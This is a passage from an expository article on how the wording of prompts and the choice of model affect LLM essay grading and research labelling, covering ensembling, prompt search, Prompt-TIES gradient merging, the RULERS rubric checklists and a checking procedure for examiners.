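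Subtracting the same number from every mark also assumes that a grader is equally strict with weak and strong essays. On the Portuguese essays, the models marked the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. These gaps exaggerate how much the models' strictness varies, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that a person overrated, and any independent grader would tend to mark those lower.

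Sunkavalli checked this on the English essays by sorting them according to one human grader's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other grader's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. An exam board would need to test for the pattern on its own essays, because where it exists, a single correction still favours weak writers over strong ones.

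A calibration applies only to the combination of model, version and rubric that produced it. Several models' severity differed considerably between the Portuguese and English essays, and it also changed with the rubric's structure. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each update would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays to detect.

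### When the marks are research data

Researchers also use models to label documents, such as by classifying sentences in party manifestos as economically left- or right-wing, and then test hypotheses on the labels. A wrong label may not harm anyone directly, but enough of them can reverse a published conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. The title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

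They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with a model's labels and then with human labels, and counted the first result as wrong if it differed from the second.

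Their overall measure combines three errors. $E_1$ is the share of cases in which the model's labels produced a significant difference where the human labels did not. When the human labels did show a difference, $E_2$ is the share in which the model's labels missed it, and $E_S$ is the share in which they gave a significant difference in the wrong direction. The risk is

$$\frac{E_1 + E_2 + E_S}{2}.$$

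For GPT-4o, these shares were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of 31%. The risk was about 50% for the smallest models, barely below the 53% for random labels.

A few changed labels can move a result from just above the usual significance threshold ($p = 0.05$) to just below it, as a few marks can move a student across a pass mark. These figures therefore don't mean that 31% of the labels were wrong. When the human result fell just short of significance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 70%. A second set of human labels would presumably also have reversed some of these close results. But errors were common even when the human result was far from the threshold.

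Using only human labels produced fewer false positives, at a rate of around 10% with just 100 labels. But small samples miss many real differences, and even 1,000 human labels led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed closely. This seems to conflict with the finding by Nakamura and colleagues that models struggle with the same texts as people, but the two studies made different comparisons. Baumann's team compared whole tasks, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed, while Nakamura's team compared texts within a task.

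### Errors from prompts and errors from models

In the same study, the researchers attribute less than 1% of the explained variance in wrong conclusions to prompts. This does not show that prompts hardly matter, because the analysis recorded only whether a prompt contained solved examples and how detailed it was. If a prompt's wording made the labels less accurate, that effect would have been counted under accuracy, a separate factor. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variance, and the choice of model accounted for just 2.5% of that 15%.

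The study's most alarming result depends on the choice of both model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A dishonest researcher would have had at least 90 combinations to choose from (18 models with five or more prompts each), far more than the handful of paraphrases that the abstract says is enough. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%, which is still far too high.

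Other studies isolate the effect of either the model or the prompt wording. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight models relabelled the data from a study of whether Russian news credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad. Some reproduced the original finding and others did not. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* tested different wordings of one prompt for rating business models. Rearranging the prompt's clauses shifted the ratings by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

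Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, proposes a standard measure for the effect of wording, called inter-prompt reliability. (This is a different Liu from those of 2021.) The idea comes from inter-rater reliability, the degree to which human markers agree, with prompts in place of people. If $p_i(x)$ is the label that text $x$ receives under prompt $i$, the agreement between two prompts over $N$ texts is

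$$\text{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(p_i(x) = p_j(x)\big),$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. Inter-prompt reliability is the average over all pairs of prompts, reported together with its standard deviation.

Liu wrote 20 versions of an instruction to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the versions, and any two versions produced the same label for about 71% of the questions on average. A majority vote over several versions made the labels more consistent, but it cannot correct an error that the versions share.

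On a second task, rating the truth of political claims on a six-level scale, pairs of prompts produced exactly the same label only 46% to 71% of the time. Liu still describes the models as insensitive to the prompt, because the standard deviation of agreement was low. A low standard deviation means only that all pairs agreed about equally often. If every pair agreed on half of the labels, it would be zero even though half of the labels changed with each rewording. The average agreement is therefore more important. Most of the changes were probably between neighbouring levels, since agreement was much higher when near misses earned partial credit.

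High inter-prompt reliability also does not show whether a model grades too severely. A model that grades every essay 15 marks too low under all 20 prompts would still have perfect reliability. To separate errors due to prompts from errors due to models, a researcher has to vary both, as in this invented example.

| Average mark (invented) | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 62 | 60 | 61 |
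| Model 2 | 50 | 53 | 51.5 |
| Average | 56 | 56.5 | |

Average marks differ by 9.5 between the two models but by only half a mark between the two wordings of the prompt. The half-mark difference understates the effect on students, because rewording the prompt lowers model 1's marks by two and raises model 2's by three, and these changes mostly cancel out in the average. The judges' scores in Messing's safety benchmark followed a similar pattern.

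Researchers who use one model and one prompt usually calculate a margin of error that allows only for their choice of texts. In two of Messing's applications, the standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the margins needed to be two to three times as wide. Labelling more texts makes the problem worse. If a grader marks ten points too low, its average over a million essays will still be ten points too low, but the margin of error will be much smaller.

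## Ways to reduce the effect of the prompt

Someone who grades with a single prompt wording cannot tell how much the mark depends on that wording. The most direct remedy is to ask the model the same question in several wordings and combine the answers, which researchers call prompt ensembling. Anyone with access to a model can do this, but using ten wordings costs ten times as much as using one.

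### Combining several wordings

Suppose there are $K$ wordings, and $\text{prompt}_i$ is the $i$-th wording with the item $x$ in its slot. The simplest method averages the probabilities that the model gives to each answer $z$:

$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(z \mid \text{prompt}_i).$$

The program then picks the answer with the highest average probability. If a service does not provide the probabilities, the user can average the marks or take the most common one.

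In an invented example, a model marks essays out of 100. Its marks are 6 points too low on average across all reasonable prompt wordings, and an essay's mark varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging the marks from four independent wordings reduces the standard deviation to $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$, but the marks are still 6 points too low on average. The typical error therefore falls only from $\sqrt{6^2 + 4^2} = 7.2$ points to $\sqrt{6^2 + 2^2} = 6.3$. Correcting the 6-point bias requires calibration on human-marked essays.

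Independence is also hard to achieve. If one person writes all four paraphrases, they may share an emphasis that the writer never noticed. When the deviations from any two wordings have a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}}.$$

If the errors from individual wordings have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4$ and a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.5$, averaging the scores from four wordings reduces the standard deviation to 3.2, compared with 2 if the errors were uncorrelated. Averaging over more wordings cannot bring it below 2.8.

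Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same loss as a number of independent votes. If the errors of $K$ votes have an average correlation of $r$, the votes are worth $K/(1 + (K-1)\,r)$ independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

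A single model's answers to different wordings may well share even more errors, since the model's gaps in knowledge stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for a stronger model, MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry only as much information as 1.04 independent votes. These figures include errors that have nothing to do with wording, so they don't show how well an ensemble removes the effect of wording.

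In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on LLM judges. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each existing judge prompt. Three people rated whether pairs of versions set the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores on the three datasets that included them.

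| Correlation with human scores | Usual prompt | Best of five | Average of five | Most common of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two texts (UPHELD) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Conversation (Topical-Chat) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Open-ended answers (LLM-Arena) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Averaging the scores from different wordings beat the best single wording on all three. Taking the most common score did worse than averaging, probably because it ignores how far apart the scores are. If five wordings give an essay 12, 12, 16, 17 and 18, the most common score is 12 and the average is 15.

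Some of the gain could come from asking the question five times rather than from wording it differently each time. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an ensemble of repeated runs, so they can't rule this out. But at their near-zero temperature, repeated runs gave the same verdict about 90% of the time, so there would have been little variation to average out.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes averaging eight answers to one prompt. This reduces the variation between runs but not the variation caused by wording. Suppose wording contributes a standard deviation of 4 points and repeated runs contribute one of 2. The average of eight runs of one wording then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16 + 4/8} = 4.1$, while the average of one run of each of eight independent wordings has one of $\sqrt{16/8 + 4/8} = 1.6$. Both methods take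 eight calls, so using different wordings is usually better.

To reduce the number of model calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus of all five wordings. Only doubtful cases then go to the other wordings. They estimate an average of two calls per item instead of five, which looks too low for scores on a scale. Their calculation applies a rate of 69% to every case, but the classifier achieves that rate only in recognising cases where the first verdict matches the consensus. On these tasks, only 44% of first verdicts matched, and allowing for that gives about three calls. The classifier would also accept the first verdict in about 15% of the cases that needed more wordings.

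Taking a majority vote over several wordings of a prompt can make labels much more consistent. In Liu's test on sorting questions, two majority votes over ten wordings each agreed on about 95% of the labels, up from 71% for two single wordings. But Liu had only 20 wordings, and two random sets of ten would share five on average, so votes over entirely different wordings would probably agree less.

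### Searching for one good prompt

Prompt search means trying several prompts on a validation set, a sample of items with known answers, and keeping the best one. It takes less computation to run because each essay then needs only one call.

The highest-scoring prompt's score on the validation set is usually too high, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose ten prompts would each be right 75% of the time in the long run, and someone tests each on 64 items. Each score has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest of the ten would be about 83% on average, although that prompt is no better than the rest. Testing all ten on the same items makes their scores more alike, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

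When a prompt is chosen because it scored best on one sample, testing it on a second sample gives a fairer estimate of how well it works. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), for example, used 64 items to optimise judge prompts automatically and reported scores on the other 572. This corrects the chosen prompt's score, but it doesn't improve a prompt that was chosen by luck.

Searching for a better wording may also gain little. In the experiment by Subasic and colleagues, the best paraphrase improved the correlation with human scores by at most 0.02, and the ranking was too uncertain to show which of the five versions was best. A search is more likely to help when the candidate prompts differ in content, for instance when only some include a model solution.

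It also has to be repeated for each new model, as the tests on psychology assignments showed. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared the best single template for two small models. The same template was best for both on about 30% of the datasets. Given the number of templates, chance would produce roughly 18%, so the best template for one model is a weak guide to the best one for another.

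### Training on many wordings

Sadrieh also measured how much a single best template could achieve. For each example, take the gap between the highest and lowest score under any template, and average these gaps to get the local span. The global span is the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates. The share that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is

$$1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

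In the earlier invented table, three wordings each led to correct answers on three of five questions, but on different questions. The global span was zero and the local span was 0.6, so 100% of the variability on individual examples came from particular pairings of template and example. Across 11 datasets and four models, such pairings accounted for 54% of this variability on average, and choosing a better template would not remove that part. The share exceeded 70% on tests of whether one statement follows from another and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

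Training can change how the model responds to every template, usually by showing it the same examples in many wordings. For each wording, the training program computes a gradient, which indicates how far and in which direction to adjust each of the model's parameters. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth.

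If five wordings pushed each parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree on 94% of the parameters. The observed figure was 57%, so the gradients agreed much more than chance would produce. They did conflict, but many of the opposing pushes may be tiny.

Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, merges the gradients in three steps:

1. In each wording's gradient, set the smallest 20% of the values to zero.
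2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values from all wordings and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with that sign and ignore the others.

Suppose four wordings give one parameter the values 5, 3, −2 and 0.1, and the first step sets the 0.1 to zero. The sum is then 6, which is positive, so the merged value is the average of the positive values, 5 and 3, which is 4. An ordinary average of all four would be about 1.5. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops values at random in the first step and scales up the rest.

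The table shows the variance in scores across templates on tasks the models had not trained on. It leaves out examples that a model failed under every template, since consistent failure would look like stability.

| Variance across templates | Ordinary training on all templates | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.026 |
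| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Merging nearly halved the variance in Llama 3.2 1B and more than halved it in Qwen3 0.6B, while their average scores fell by 2.2 and 0.7 points. It had little effect on the two larger models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which trains only added parameters. That is plausible, but only the larger models used LoRA, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of model size.

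The benefit also depends heavily on how answers are scored. The table uses a measure of how closely the model's written answer overlaps with the correct one. When the model only had to rank the permitted answers, merging reduced the variance by 8% in Llama 3.2 1B and 2% in Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh argues that ranking hides sensitivity that users would notice in written answers. Merging may also have mainly made the answers more consistent in form, which would matter less to someone who only needs a mark.

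Merging requires access to the model's parameters, so users of closed models cannot apply it. It also needs enough memory for a separate gradient for each wording. Nobody has tested it on essay marking. The fine-tuned exam graders whose scores hardly changed with a "strict" preamble are more relevant evidence that training can help.

### Fixing the scoring specification

Another approach keeps the model as it is and limits how freely it can interpret the rubric. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, call their version RULERS. It works in three stages:

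1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items with rules about the evidence each item needs. The program saves this checklist and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. The grader gives each item 0, 1 or 2 and quotes supporting sentences. The program checks that the quotes really occur in the text.
3. A statistical formula, fitted to 200 human-scored texts, converts the results to the human scale.

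If an essay scores 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on a trait's five items, it has 6 of 10 possible points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that is $1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4$ before the final stage. The next table shows GPT-4o mini's agreement with human marks (quadratic weighted kappa) on two essay collections.

| Agreement with human marks | Direct mark | Direct mark, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
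| DREsS | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Calibration alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. The rest cannot all be due to the fixed checklist, because RULERS also gives the calibration formula several trait scores instead of one mark. When Hong and colleagues let the model reinterpret the rubric for each text, agreement fell on all four datasets, but no drop was much larger than its standard error.

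The RULERS study tested sensitivity by reversing the order of the rubric in one version and rewording it in another. It reports that RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable, while agreement shifted more for methods that put the rubric directly into the prompt. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used only GPT-4o mini and stable agreement over a whole dataset can hide changes in individual marks.

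Locking the checklist also doesn't remove the variation in how it is written. The researchers ran the conversion three times for each rubric. For summaries, the number of items that required a quote from a single sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. All students in one exam would face the same checklist, which is fairer than a standard that drifts from essay to essay. But another school with the same rubric could get a noticeably different checklist.

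RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per ASAP essay, compared with 1,400 for a direct mark, and each new task needs its own human-scored texts. Hong and colleagues still recommend human review when a score has substantial consequences.

### A checking procedure for LLM graders

Someone who has to use an LLM grader can combine the cheaper methods:

1. Before marking begins, save the exact prompt, model version and settings, and decide how to combine the marks.
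2. Write four paraphrases of the prompt, and ask colleagues whether all five versions set the same task.
3. Mark about 100 documents under every version, and mark them five times under the original version.
4. For both sets of marks, report the range of average marks, the share of documents whose mark changed and the share that crossed a grade boundary.
5. Compare the marks with human marks on the same documents, to find errors that all versions share.
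6. In the real exam, mark each document under all five versions. If they disagree about the grade, send the document to a person who has not seen the marks.
7. Send a random sample of the other documents to a person too.

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, though not the whole procedure.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fix the prompt | Tested on essays as part of RULERS, with a small and uncertain benefit |
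| Check the paraphrases with people | Tested on prompts for LLM judges |
| Compare rewording with repetition | Tested on LLM judges by Bellibatlu and colleagues |
| Report the spread | The measures work, but nobody has tested whether reporting them improves decisions |
| Compare with human marks | Tested on essays by Sunkavalli |
| Send disagreements to a person | Tested only indirectly |
| Check a random sample | Not tested as part of such a procedure |

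Subasic and colleagues ran the indirect test by dropping every item on which no score received more than half of the five votes. On the remaining items, the correlation with human scores was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55 on the three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for the average over all items. Disagreement between wordings therefore seems to be a useful warning sign. But the rise may be partly an artefact, since removing items with middling scores can raise a correlation without making the other scores more accurate. Examiners also can't leave a student ungraded, and nobody in the experiment marked the dropped items again.

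The number of documents that need human review can be large. In the earlier invented exam, 20 of the 1,000 students were at each mark near the pass mark. If wording moves marks with a standard deviation of 4, the highest and lowest of five independent marks are 9.3 points apart on average. About $20 \times 9.3 = 186$ students would then pass under some versions of the prompt and fail under others. With a standard deviation of 1, there would be about 47. Using more versions would produce more disagreements, so the examiner should decide in advance how many to use.

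Agreement between versions of a prompt does not guarantee a correct mark. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. An examiner who reviewed only the disagreements would miss these errors, and could easily miss more if the same model answered five wordings of one prompt.
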